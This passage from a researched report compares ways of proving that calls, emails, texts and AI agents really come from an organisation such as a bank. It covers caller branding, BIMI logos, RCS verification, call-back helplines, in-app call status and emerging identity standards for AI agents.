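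The other dispute is about competition. INCOMPAS, whose members compete with the largest carriers, fears that a few branding companies will become gatekeepers and charge everyone else to get a name displayed. It wants the FCC to support Rich Call Data as the open standard and to require proprietary services to work with it. Verizon and CTIA prefer to let companies choose their technology. In 2023 a group of businesses that make calls, including financial and insurance companies, told the FCC that services claiming to remove mistaken spam labels either failed or cost too much, according to TransNexus' *Comments on FCC proposed robocall rules*. If Northfield had to buy a separate service for each large carrier, it might brand its calls to only some customers, and it could not then tell people to expect its name.

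The comment period closed on 3 February 2026, and *Beyond the Banners* (Christensen, 2026) still described the rules as proposals in June. In October the FCC changed its rules on opting out of automated calls and on banks' fraud alerts, both of which it had raised in the same document. The law firm Wiley's summary, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, lists no caller-name rule among the changes, so that part appears to be pending. In July, INCOMPAS's *Reply Comments Combatting Illegal Robocalls Through FCC Numbering Policies* (2026) still asked the FCC to make phone companies rely on signed call data instead of proprietary branding.

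A separate FCC proposal could improve the vetting behind the names. It would require originating companies to collect each customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and a second phone number, according to TransNexus' *Flood of comments received for FCC's proposed KYC rules*.

### Logos beside email

BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification) lets a mail service show a company's logo beside its messages. To use BIMI, Northfield must first have a DMARC enforcement policy. The bank then applies for a certificate that links its logo to its domain, and publishes the location of the logo and certificate in its DNS records. When a message from the bank passes DMARC, Gmail checks the certificate and displays the logo.

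Gmail accepts two types of certificate. For a Verified Mark Certificate, the issuer checks that the applicant exists, controls the domain and has registered the logo as a trademark. Gmail adds a blue tick to messages from senders with this certificate. A Common Mark Certificate is for logos without a trademark, and the applicant must show that it has used the logo publicly for at least a year. Gmail then shows the logo but no tick. Yahoo can display logos without a certificate, so a logo in one mail service may have had much less vetting than the same logo in another.

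A trademark check supports the ownership claim better than DMARC alone. An impostor who registers northfield-alerts.example can easily pass DMARC but should find it much harder to get a certificate for Northfield's logo. The check is imperfect because two businesses in different industries or countries can legally own similar trademarks. It also doesn't protect against a hijacked mailbox, since the thief's messages would carry the real logo.

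Gmail introduced its blue tick in May 2023. Within weeks Chris Plummer, a security engineer, reported a fraudulent email that appeared to come from the delivery company UPS and carried both its logo and the tick. Gmail had been accepting messages that passed only SPF, a test that a stranger's message can pass if it is sent through a server shared by many customers. Google at first dismissed the report, then began requiring a DKIM signature as well. The trademark vetting had worked properly, but Gmail had shown the logo and tick on a message that UPS never sent.

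### Verified chats

RCS (Rich Communication Services) is the successor to ordinary text messaging on Android phones, and Apple added it to iPhones in 2024. A business that uses it can appear with a name, a logo and a verification mark. To get them, Northfield or its messaging company sets up a business profile. On Google's platform, which many networks use, Google asks a representative of the brand to confirm that the messaging company may act for it, and the networks must also approve the profile before it can reach their customers.

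The platform adds the name and logo from the approved profile, so a sender cannot simply type "Northfield" as they can with an unprotected sender ID. The mark supports the ownership claim and part of the authority claim, because somebody at the bank has confirmed who may send messages for it. But a thief who breaks into the messaging company's account can still send verified messages.

Not every phone can receive RCS, and businesses commonly send an ordinary text when an RCS message can't be delivered. A Northfield customer may therefore get a verified chat one day and a genuine plain text the next, so she cannot treat a plain text as a warning sign.

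### What happened to the blue tick

Twitter began verifying accounts in 2009, after complaints about people impersonating celebrities. Its staff gave a blue tick to accounts they judged authentic and of public interest. On 9 November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the tick as part of a subscription costing $7.99 a month, without checking subscribers' identities. The new tick looked the same as the old one, and readers had to click on it to find out why an account had it.

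The next day an account called @EliLillyandCo, with a paid tick and the drug company's logo, announced that insulin was now free. Eli Lilly's real account was @LillyPad, which arguably looked less official. The false post stayed up for hours and spread widely, and Eli Lilly apologised to people who had seen it. The company's shares fell by more than 4% the following day. Many people blamed the post, but other drug companies' shares fell too, and nobody has shown how much of the loss the post caused.

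The identifier claim was true, because the account really was @EliLillyandCo, but the ownership claim was false. Under the old rules the tick had been evidence for the ownership claim, while under the new ones it was evidence that the account holder had paid $7.99. Millions of readers had learned the old meaning over 13 years, so the impostor still benefited from the tick's reputation.

Twitter suspended the sale within days. When it resumed in December, companies could get a gold tick and governments a grey one. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 299 people, chosen to resemble the US population, about the change. More than half misunderstood what Twitter required for verification, and over 80% misunderstood the gold and grey ticks.

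In December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under the Digital Services Act. One of its three grounds was that the blue tick deceives users, because anyone can pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who is behind the account.

An earlier study, *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019), was more encouraging. In two online experiments, 748 and 2,041 participants saw tweets from unfamiliar accounts, with or without a tick. The tick had no significant effect on whether people would share a tweet or act on it. Most participants seemed to understand that a real person can post something false. However, the experiments did not test how people react to a tick beside a name they already trust, the combination that made the Eli Lilly account persuasive.

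### Company names in browsers

Web browsers provide the longest record of how people respond to verified company names. From about 2007, a company could buy an Extended Validation certificate, which the issuer granted only after checking that the company legally existed. Browsers then displayed the company's name beside the web address, often in green.

*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested the green display by asking 27 people to decide whether websites were real or fake. The display did not help untrained participants spot the fakes. Participants who had read instructions about the browser's security features were more likely to accept both real and fake sites as genuine. A study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit from the display, but the effect of the instructions suggests that teaching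 customers about ticks could make them more likely to trust impostors.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 bank customers to carry out online banking tasks and removed the security indicators one by one. When they removed the signs of an encrypted connection, every participant still entered a password. They then removed the picture each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's real site, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords.

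Google tested the company-name display on a far larger scale. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid the name from some Chrome users during ordinary browsing and compared their behaviour with other users'. Most measures of behaviour did not differ between the two groups. The users were on genuine sites, so the experiment did not directly test whether the name protects against fraud. But people who do not react when the name disappears from their bank's real site are unlikely to notice that it is missing from a fake one.

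The names could also mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll founded a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as the well-known payments company in another state. The issuer vetted him correctly and gave him a valid certificate in that name. Chrome and Firefox moved company names out of the address bar in autumn 2019, so users now have to open a menu to see them.

### Warnings and names on phone calls

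Caller names may work better than browser names, because people look at the screen to decide whether to answer. In *Are You Going to Answer That?*, Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020) tested the warnings used by anti-robocall apps. The most effective warnings made people up to 43% less likely to answer an unwanted call, but that benefit disappeared when the call displayed a number the participant knew. This is good reason to expect that a familiar bank's name would also be persuasive.

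Most of the figures on verified names come from companies that sell them. The FCC cites a 2025 survey by TNS in which 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name, 76% if it also showed a logo, and 78% if it also gave the reason for the call. The logo and reason seem to add little beyond the name, although the survey recorded only what people said they would do. TransUnion reports that people are up to 105% more likely to answer a branded call, and that as many as 88% of business calls go unanswered. If both figures applied to the same calls, branding would raise the answer rate from 12% to about 25%, a large improvement but still far below the 73% in the TNS survey.

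Recipients need to see who is calling. In a 2021 First Orion survey, 78% of people said they had missed an important call in the previous month because they did not answer an unidentified caller. A customer who misses Northfield's call about a suspicious payment can lose money.

But an answer rate cannot show whether a mark makes people safer, because it would also rise if impostors obtained the mark. Suppose Northfield calls 1,000 customers in a month and impostors call 250 in its name. Without verified names, 12% of people answer, and one in ten of those who answer an impostor loses money. When a caller has a verified name, twice as many people answer, and if that caller is an impostor, two in ten of those who answer lose money. The last two rows differ only in how often impostors pass the vetting and get a verified name.

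| Situation | Real calls answered | Fake calls answered | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verified names | 120 | 30 | 3 |
| All real calls and 1 in 50 fake calls have the name | 240 | about 31 | about 3.2 |
| All real calls and 1 in 5 fake calls have the name | 240 | 36 | 4.8 |

The bank reaches 120 more customers whether vetting is strict or lax, but the number of people who lose money barely changes with strict vetting and rises by 60% with lax vetting. A vendor's answer-rate figures would look excellent in both cases. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 12%, and the true effect of a verified name on a victim's trust is unknown.

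The calculation also assumes that people treat unmarked calls as they did before. If Northfield's customers learned to hang up whenever its name was missing, the number of victims could fall sharply. The bank would first have to get its name onto every genuine call, which old equipment and competing branding services currently prevent. Customers would also have to notice when the name was missing and act on it. In the banking experiment, 23 of the 25 people either did not notice this kind of absence or did not act on it.

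## Confirming a contact through a channel the customer already trusts

All the schemes described so far test something that arrives with the message, such as its number, address or logo. A customer can instead ask the organisation directly. When the woman from the "fraud team" rings, the customer hangs up and dials the number on the back of her bank card. Whoever answers can check whether Northfield called her and whether there has been a suspicious payment.

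Checking through a trusted channel can test the content claim, which a signature cannot settle, because a member of staff can say whether Northfield really wants the savings moved. It also works when an impostor has taken over a genuine account. The Singapore Police Force counted 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which scammers used hijacked WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money. Victims typically discovered the scam by checking with the account's owner, but only after they had paid.

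| Method | What must already be secure | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialling a known number | The source of the number, the phone line and the bank's own phone system | Hang up, find the number and wait for an answer |
| Dialling a short national number | The phone companies' routing and the helpline's links to banks or police | Hang up and remember three or four digits |
| Checking call status in a banking app | The app, the phone it runs on and the bank's record of its own calls | Open the app during the call and believe it over the caller |
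| Looking in a secure inbox | The customer's login and the bank's messaging system | Log in the usual way and look for the message |
| Using a web address with a restricted ending | The body that issues the addresses, and the browser | Type the address or read it correctly |

### Hanging up and dialling

The FCC advises people who get a call from a supposed bank to hang up and ring the customer service number on their card or account statement. The source of the number matters because many impostors now supply one. *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026), from the Australian bank CommBank, describes a scam that begins with a text or email asking the customer to ring about a problem. There is no link to click, and ringing feels cautious. The customer then hears hold music and a menu of options, as she would at a real call centre. In Ireland, some fraudsters play recordings taken from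 banks' real phone lines, according to RTÉ's *'Game of cat and mouse'*. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, a banking regulator, had already warned about false hotline numbers in *Bogus Bank Hotline Numbers* (2017).

Impostors also offer customers a check that sounds similar but is worthless. According to *Is it really your bank calling?*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, they ask the customer to compare the number on her screen with the one on her card or the bank's website. The two will match if the impostor has spoofed the bank's number. Dialling the number on her card or the website should connect her to the bank, whatever her screen shows.

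Even then, an impostor can sometimes stay on the line after the customer hangs up and intercept her next call. NatWest recommends using a different phone or, failing that, first calling someone you know to check that the line is clear. In *Scam watch*, a Which? advice column, Lipson suggests using another line or waiting at least 15 minutes, which is a long time for someone who believes a thief is emptying her account.

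To make checking easier, regulators and banks in Hong Kong have published a list of hotlines for verifying callers since 2015, according to HKMA's *Bogus Phone Calls Purported To Be From Banks* (2018). Bank employees who call customers also give their full name and an identifying number, such as a phone extension or staff number (HKMA, 2024). A customer can therefore ask the hotline about a particular caller, rather than whether anyone at the bank has been trying to reach her.

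### 159 and 1799

People in Britain can check whether a call really came from their bank by dialling 159. Stop Scams UK, an industry group of banks, phone companies and technology firms, launched the number in September 2021. A recorded message asks callers which bank they want and connects them to it, and the bank's staff then say whether the earlier call was genuine. According to Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls*, the service covered 99.2% of UK current accounts when it reached one million calls, though a few phone companies had not yet connected to it. MoneyWeek's *159* notes that phone providers charge for the calls.

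A number this short spares the customer from searching for the right one, during which a frightened person might ring a number from the scam text instead. But she still has to hang up on someone who may be telling her to act immediately.

Singapore's 1799 is a scam helpline number. Its agents cannot check a bank's records to confirm who made a call, but they can recognise a fraudster's story. In Mothership's *Daily calls to S'pore ScamShield helpline increase from 30 to 700* (2025), an agent describes a woman who rang while driving to hand over S$38,000 in cash. A supposed police officer had accused her of money laundering and threatened her with arrest. She kept asking whether it was really a scam and whether she would get into trouble for not paying. The agent calmed her down and suggested she drive to a police station instead. Another caller had already withdrawn S$40,000 and believed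 an "undercover officer" was waiting downstairs for it, but neither caller lost any money.

These cases show that a check can work even very late in a fraud, and that a frightened person may need someone to talk to as well as a yes-or-no answer. They can't be used to estimate how often a call succeeds, because the helpline's staff chose them.

### Apps that show who is calling

A banking app can confirm whether a caller is from the bank without a second phone call. Monzo, a British bank, introduced this feature in 2023. According to Monzo's *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* (2023), a customer opens the app during a call and sees a message showing whether she is talking to the bank. If she is not, she can tap the message to report the fraud. If her phone is offline, the app shows that it is, and Monzo advises her not to speak to anyone claiming to be from the bank until she has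 reconnected.

The Which? article *New Nationwide call checker tool* compares similar tools from other banks. Nationwide customers open a menu and see either the name of the employee they are speaking to or the words "You're not on a call with us." Revolut's app detects that the customer is on a call and shows a warning automatically. Barclays customers can ask the caller to send a notification to their app.

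In Singapore, major retail banks now send a notice through their apps whenever they begin a call. Customers then don't have to ask, but when an impostor rings, they have to realise that no notice has appeared. The experiments with browsers and banking websites suggest that many people would not. A status screen is safer in this respect because anyone who opens it gets a definite answer.

The app's answer also depends on the bank's records. If Northfield hires an outside call centre and does not register the centre's calls in its system, the app will tell customers to hang up on genuine callers. Impostors may exploit doubt about whether the app is right. Monzo warns customers not to believe a caller who blames a technical fault or claims to work for a specialist team that the app does not show.

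### Secure inboxes and restricted web endings

For less urgent matters, Northfield can put a message in the customer's inbox in its app or on its website and send her a text saying only that something is waiting. She opens the app as she normally would, without following a link. An impostor can copy the text, but he cannot put anything in the inbox unless he breaks into her account or the bank's system. Monzo applies the same idea to phone calls, which it always arranges first through the chat in its app. A customer who receives an unarranged call from "Monzo" can hang up without checking further. An inbox can be slow, because some customers may not log in for days.

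Governments can reserve a web ending, such as .gov in the United States or .gov.sg in Singapore, for public bodies. People who type such an address, or save it in advance, can use the site to check whether a letter or phone number is genuine. Checking a link is harder, because the reserved ending must come at the end of the domain name, just before the first single slash, and anybody can own an address with "gov" in the middle.

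Exceptions make the rule harder to apply. A banner on the website of Singapore's National Crime Prevention Council says that official website links end with .gov.sg, but the site's own address ends in .org.sg. A customer who follows this advice strictly would distrust the council, which promotes the 1799 helpline. If she makes an exception, she learns that a site can be official without the official ending, and an impostor could exploit that belief.

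### Use and prevented losses

Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026) reports that the 159 helpline connected more than 400,000 calls, with daily volume up 29% on the previous year. It also gives a hypothetical saving of £4.5 million, which assumes that 1% of the calls each prevented a loss of £1,000. The saving would be almost nine times as large using the document's own figure for the average loss to bank impersonation, £8,800, and a tenth as large if only 0.1% of calls prevented a loss.

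The 1799 helpline handled more than 128,000 calls and online chats in its first year, according to the National Crime Prevention Council's *1st Anniversary of the 1799 ScamShield Helpline*, and about 80% of callers wanted to know whether something was a scam. Calls rose from 30 a day to between 500 and 700, but the helpline had also extended its hours from weekday office hours to 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Cases of fraudsters posing as officials had nearly tripled too, from 589 in the first half of 2024 to 1,762 in the same period of 2025. Longer hours and more fraud could both have increased calls even if the helpline prevented no fraud.

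The app figures have similar limits:

- Monzo reported about 700 fraud reports a month through call status in 2023, and more than 18,000 in total by early 2026. Some of those customers would have hung up anyway, and the total leaves out anyone who lost money without opening the app.
- CommBank (2024) said that CallerCheck was used 3.8 million times in the year to June 2024. With this tool, staff trigger a message in the customer's app so that each side can confirm the other, as CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* explains. Many of these uses were probably ordinary identity checks on genuine calls. Customers' scam losses halved that year, but the bank had several other measures in place, including one that it credits with preventing A$40 million in scam payments.
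- Nationwide estimates that it prevents £300,000 in losses each month, but through a separate service in which staff discuss a risky payment with the customer before she makes it.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled evaluation of call-back advice, the 159 and 1799 phone lines, or in-app call status. A bank could test in-app call status fairly easily by giving it to randomly chosen customers first and comparing their losses with other customers' losses.

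The closest experiment tested a different check, a code included in the message. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, gave 780 people in Nigeria, most of them small business owners, a five-digit code that would identify genuine messages from the organisers. Three weeks later, everyone received a text asking for their month and year of birth, and a random selection of the texts included the recipient's code. About 28% of people replied when the code was there and 25% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common reason for not replying was being busy or forgetting, so the result is weak evidence of whether people trusted the code.

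The experiment also tested up to 25 minutes of training in the signs of fraud. The more detailed training made people more confident in their judgements but no more accurate. This supports call-back advice, which does not require people to tell a good imitation from the real thing.

This method works only if customers follow the advice, and the available surveys record only what people say they do. In Credit One Bank's *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers*, a June 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, nearly half said they would not trust any communication from a bank until they had called back on a known number. In a British survey of 2,000 people for Nationwide, 53% said they hang up as soon as they become suspicious, according to The Independent's *People receiving two scam calls each week on average, survey indicates* (2026). But a skilled impostor tries to prevent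 suspicion. Research by Which? found that victims had often questioned the scammer or tried to carry out checks, but that urgency and coaching had overcome their efforts.

### When genuine contact looks like fraud

Banks make their own advice harder to follow when their real calls and messages resemble an impostor's. Monzo says its staff always ask security questions before discussing an account by phone, yet the same page lists "any personal information" among the things it will never ask for. Arranging the call in the app first removes much of the danger. When a bank calls unannounced and asks the same questions, customers lack that protection and get used to answering questions from strangers.

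Links cause the same problem. When Which? (2021) compared British banks, Barclays and Danske Bank had removed links and phone numbers from their text alerts, but Tesco Bank still included them in a few messages to customers in financial difficulty. Even a few exceptions matter, because customers can reject every text with a link only if their bank never sends one. Hong Kong's rule is narrower. HKMA's *Scam alert related to banks* (2025) tells the public that banks will not text or email links to their websites for carrying out transactions. In New Zealand, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme (2025) says a bank should never ask customers to click on a link in a text.

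*Business communications*, guidance from the British government's NCSC, tells organisations not to ask for personal details, to avoid links and urgent language, and to use as few phone numbers as possible. It also recommends letting customers be the ones to make contact when they need to provide personal information, because this "significantly inhibits fraudsters". The advice is reasonable, but there seems to be no study comparing fraud at banks that follow it with banks that don't.

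Confirming one call does not authenticate the next, and an impostor can cite the earlier genuine contact to seem credible. Lipson's column answers a Barclays customer named Ian, who distrusted a call from the fraud team, hung up and rang the number on his card. The call was genuine, and the bank replaced his card. Two days after the new card arrived, another caller claimed to be from Barclays and asked for one-time passcodes. Ian objected that the texts containing the codes said not to share them. The caller replied that Ian knew it was Barclays because the bank had contacted him before, and Ian read out the codes. He became suspicious only when another code arrived, for a payment of more than £900.

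### Cloned voices and millions of contacts

A better cloned voice does not weaken this kind of check, because the check does not use the voice. If Fideuram's chairman had ended the supposed lawyer's call and called the law firm on a number he already had, he would probably have reached the real lawyer. A convincing clone can still do harm if people trust it enough to skip the check. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, therefore recommends verifying any unexpected request for money or a security code through a phone number or app you already trust, even if the caller sounds like your grandchild.

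The main drawback is the staff time needed to check large numbers of genuine messages. The 391 million "gov.sg" texts that MDDI reported work out at nearly half a million a day. If one recipient in a thousand rang to check, the government would receive almost 500 extra calls a day, about as many as the 1799 helpline received daily in September 2025 about scams of every kind. If one in a hundred rang, the nearly 5,000 calls would take about 800 hours of staff time a day, at ten minutes each.

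Automation makes this imbalance worse, because an extra outgoing call costs the institution very little, while each customer still needs several minutes to check it. An in-app status screen suits high volumes better, since the bank can answer each query automatically at almost no cost, but it does not help people who lack the app.

Some people will deal with the burden by ignoring genuine contact. More than half of respondents to the Credit One survey said they had stopped answering calls from numbers they did not recognise. MDDI (2026) told Singapore's parliament that scam warnings may discourage residents from taking legitimate calls from officials, but that this had not yet significantly affected public services.

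## Tying an AI agent to the organisation it speaks for

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out tasks, such as making phone calls, with little supervision. An institutional agent is one that an organisation has authorised to communicate or act in its name. Northfield Bank's agent could ring ten thousand customers in a day. It would be impractical for them all to ring back to check that the call was genuine, but their phones could check every call automatically if the agent supplied machine-readable proof that it acts for the bank.

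A stranger dealing with such an agent needs to be able to check five things:

- The legal entity behind it. "Northfield" might be the bank, its insurance subsidiary or an unrelated company with the same name.
- The key it signs with. Otherwise anybody could attach the bank's details to their own agent.
- Which agent or service is running. The bank may have one agent for card fraud and another for selling mortgages.
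- Who operates it. The bank may hire a specialist company to run its agents.
- Whether the credential is still valid. The bank may have withdrawn the agent this morning.

Together these would support the ownership claim and one part of the authority claim, that the bank appointed the agent. They would not show the limits of the agent's authority.

The customer can learn almost none of this from a phone number. When a call has level A, the phone company vouches for the subscriber's right to use the number, but an employee, a recording or an agent could be calling from it. A domain is better because the bank controls it directly. However, an ordinary web certificate shows only that somebody controls northfield.example, not which company does. The domain also covers everything the bank does online, so it stays valid when Northfield withdraws a faulty agent. A phone that checks only the domain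 may therefore keep accepting that agent.

### Proving which company it is

Financial regulators already identify companies by the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks use when they report trades. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit body in Basel, oversees the LEI. The codes are public, so an impostor can quote Northfield's code as easily as the bank can.

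The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, puts the code into a signed credential. GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)* describes it as a way to check by computer the identity, authority and role of people who act for an organisation. An international standard has covered it since 2024. The credentials form a chain:

1. GLEIF approves an issuer. Under GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0* (2026), GLEIF's authorised representatives must verify identities before the issuer gets its own credential.
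2. The issuer vets Northfield and gives it a credential containing its LEI.
3. Further credentials connect named people to their roles at Northfield.

A relying party checks each signature, starting with the one on the credential it receives and ending with GLEIF's. It can also automatically check for revoked credentials, according to GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025).

The chain normally ends with a person, so Northfield would have to add a link for its agent. GLEIF argues that an agent should carry machine-readable proof of the organisation's legal identity, the agent's authority and the limits of that authority. It criticises many efforts to identify agents for stopping at the device or the individual credential. GLEIF would benefit if agents needed LEIs, but the criticism is fair, because a bank's customer cares more about who sent the agent than which computer it runs on.

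There is little sign so far that the vLEI is widely used. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports on Project Aperta, a prototype that the Bank for International Settlements tested with commercial banks and financial technology companies. The project concerned sharing financial data across borders, not calls to the public. In August 2026, GLEIF was still exploring how to link AI agents' payment identities to a vLEI.

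In November 2025 the European Commission proposed another kind of company credential, the European Business Wallet. This is software in which a company would keep official documents, such as proof of its registration and of who may sign for it. Public authorities would have to accept the wallets. A wallet could give good evidence of the legal entity behind an agent, because official registers would back the documents. But the proposal is mainly about companies' dealings with authorities and one another, and a customer's phone would need its own software to read the credentials.

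### Publishing keys and describing agents

A bank with many agents will change their keys often, and asking an outside issuer for a new credential each time would be slow. Northfield can instead publish its current public keys in a key directory, a file at a standard location on its website. A phone fetches the file over an encrypted connection and checks the website's certificate to confirm that the file came from northfield.example. DKIM uses a similar method for email, with public keys published in the DNS.

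A key directory ties a key to a domain, and nobody outside the bank has to approve the keys. To withdraw a key, Northfield deletes it from the file, although a phone that has saved an old copy will still accept the key until it fetches a new one. The directory does not identify the company that controls the domain. Northfield could identify itself as that company by having the domain included in its entity credential.

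An agent card is a file that describes one agent, including its name, its provider, what it can do and how other software can contact it. The format comes from Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents that Google launched in 2025 and then handed to the Linux Foundation. Signing the card is optional. An impostor can write "Northfield Bank" in the provider field and sign the card with their own key, so a valid signature doesn't show that the card came from the bank unless there is reliable evidence that the key belongs to the bank.

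GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has proposed an Agent Name Service that ties agents' identities to domain names. Technology Policy Institute (2026) lists the proposal in a summary of responses to a US government consultation on the security of agents. Several other organisations also wanted agents to have unique credentials that the agents' owners could revoke at machine speed.

### Identifying the running software

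If Northfield approves the fourth version of its card-fraud agent, its computers need a way to tell that version from an old one or from another program on the same machine. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) gives identities to running programs, which engineers call workloads.

Northfield registers a description of the program, including its packaged version and the machines that may run it. When the program starts, a small helper on the same machine inspects it and reports to a central server. If the program matches the description, the server issues it a certificate with a name like spiffe://northfield.example/card-fraud/v4. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the helper renews it. Nobody has to store a password in the program. SPIRE is the best-known software for this.

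The certificate proves that a program matches what Northfield registered, but not that the agent behaves well. It gives a stranger little assurance, because Northfield runs the server that issues it and anyone can set up a server with a similar name. Companies have used SPIFFE inside their own networks for years, but it was not designed for customers' phones.

Short-lived identities suit agents that may exist for only a few minutes. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also favours giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity.

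### Signing each request

When Northfield's agent investigates a payment, it might ask a shop's website whether an order is genuine. Many programs identify themselves to websites with an API key or a bearer token, strings of characters that work like a cloakroom ticket, since anyone who gets a copy can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that neither proves identity. HTTP message signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, avoid this problem by having the agent sign each web request:

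1. The agent selects the parts of the request to sign, including the name of the shop's website, and adds the time, an expiry time and a label for its key.
2. It signs them with its secret key and sends the signature with the request.
3. The shop's website finds the public key with that label, and checks the signature and the expiry time.

The signature covers the shop's own address, so the shop cannot reuse it elsewhere. A thief who copies the request can use it only until it expires.

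Web Bot Auth is a set of conventions for identifying automated visitors by these signatures. Each request points to the operator's key directory, so a website can check the signature of an agent that has never visited before. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google wrote early drafts, and a working group of the task force took up the subject in 2025. That year OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, began recognising signed agents.

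Web Bot Auth proves that a request came from someone holding a key that a particular domain lists. It works between an agent and a website, so it does not help a person who answers the phone check who is calling.

| Layer | What it proves | Who issues it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLEI | Which legal entity, and who acts for it | Issuers that GLEIF has approved | An established standard, with prototypes; agent uses are exploratory |
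| EU business wallet | Official facts about a company | Registers and approved providers | Planned |
| Key directory | Which keys a domain's owner uses | The domain's owner | In use for some web agents |
| Signed agent card | Who wrote an agent's description | The agent's provider | Part of a public protocol; signing is optional |
| SPIFFE | Which approved program is running | The organisation running it | Established inside companies |
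| HTTP message signatures and Web Bot Auth | Which key holder sent a web request | The agent signs with its operator's key | In use between some AI companies and websites |

Some vendors have started to bundle these layers. Cisco has released a framework that assigns, verifies and manages agents' credentials. GrokingClaw's *NIST NCCoE Public Comment* describes an 8,600-line program that combines agent cards, SPIFFE names, HTTP message signatures and delegation. If a small company can combine them, they are probably technically compatible, but getting millions of strangers' devices to accept the same credentials is a much bigger task.

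### The NIST concept paper

NIST's cybersecurity guidance influences many companies outside the government. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests three uses for agents inside organisations: helping staff with everyday work such as calendars and policy documents, analysing and responding to security threats, and developing and deploying software.

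The paper names six standards or groups of standards:

- Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to outside tools and data.
- OAuth lets a service grant a program limited access without giving it the user's password.
- OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to tell a service who has logged in.
- SPIFFE and SPIRE identify running programs.
- SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems.
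- Next Generation Access Control decides who may use what, from the characteristics of the user and the resource.

These would help Northfield decide whether its card-fraud agent may open a customer's transaction history. The customer has a different problem, because a service can use an OAuth token only if it has agreed to accept it, and her phone has no such arrangement with Northfield's systems. The paper's list includes neither credentials for legal entities nor HTTP message signatures, though the paper invites suggestions.

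Booth and colleagues say the first project will not address external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might cover agents that face the public. Starting inside companies is sensible because an employer controls both the agent and the systems it enters. But this leaves out the bank's call to a customer, because the bank's agent is external to her phone and comes from a source not yet established as trustworthy.

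The paper also raises but does not answer harder questions, including what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action.

Comments on the paper closed on 2 April, with more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Some respondents wanted a wider scope. The Digital Chamber, a trade association for the digital asset industry, asked NIST to include consumer-facing and government agents, warning that standards written for companies alone would have gaps "from day one". SpruceID, which builds software for digital credentials, asked NIST in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) to show how agents could use existing formats such as those behind mobile driving licences.

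NIST's first detailed article drawing on the comments, *Back to the Future*, appeared in August. It first objects to people sharing their passwords with agents, because a service then cannot tell a person from their agent or prove later which of them acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It considers existing standards a good start for companies but says consumer cases are harder, because a company has little control over the agents its customers use. The FIDO Alliance, whose standards underlie passkeys, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

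Most of the article is about agents that companies and their staff use, and it warns against habits such as relying on long-lived keys and giving agents overly broad access. Its short passage on consumers covers the agents that customers bring to a company. It barely addresses how a company's own agent should prove its identity to a customer.

In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared as the second article in the series. Galluzzo was due to present the lessons from the comments, and their effect on the planned project, at a conference on 10 November. On the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE offers a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence,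 where the concept paper used "AI".) The page still lists a draft project description as a future step, so a working demonstration is probably some way off.

In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identities of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

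### Research on IDs for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one conversation with one user. If Northfield's card-fraud agent is handling 500 calls, there are 500 instances. One may malfunction while the others work properly, so an investigator needs to know which one a customer is complaining about.

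An ID would contain a unique identifier and some attributes. A simple identifier would have a part for the system and a part for the instance, such as card-fraud-v4:88213. The attributes might include the organisation running the system, its documentation, past incidents and links to any other instances that created it. The recipient could trust an ID only if four conditions held:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
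2. The author named on it really created it.
3. It belongs to the instance presenting it.
4. The recipient trusts the author.

A digital signature can expose an altered ID or a false author. Tying the ID to the right instance takes more work, because anyone who has received a genuine ID can copy it and attach it to another agent. The paper leaves aside the social question of whether to trust the author. It also notes that an ID can meet these conditions and still contain mistakes.

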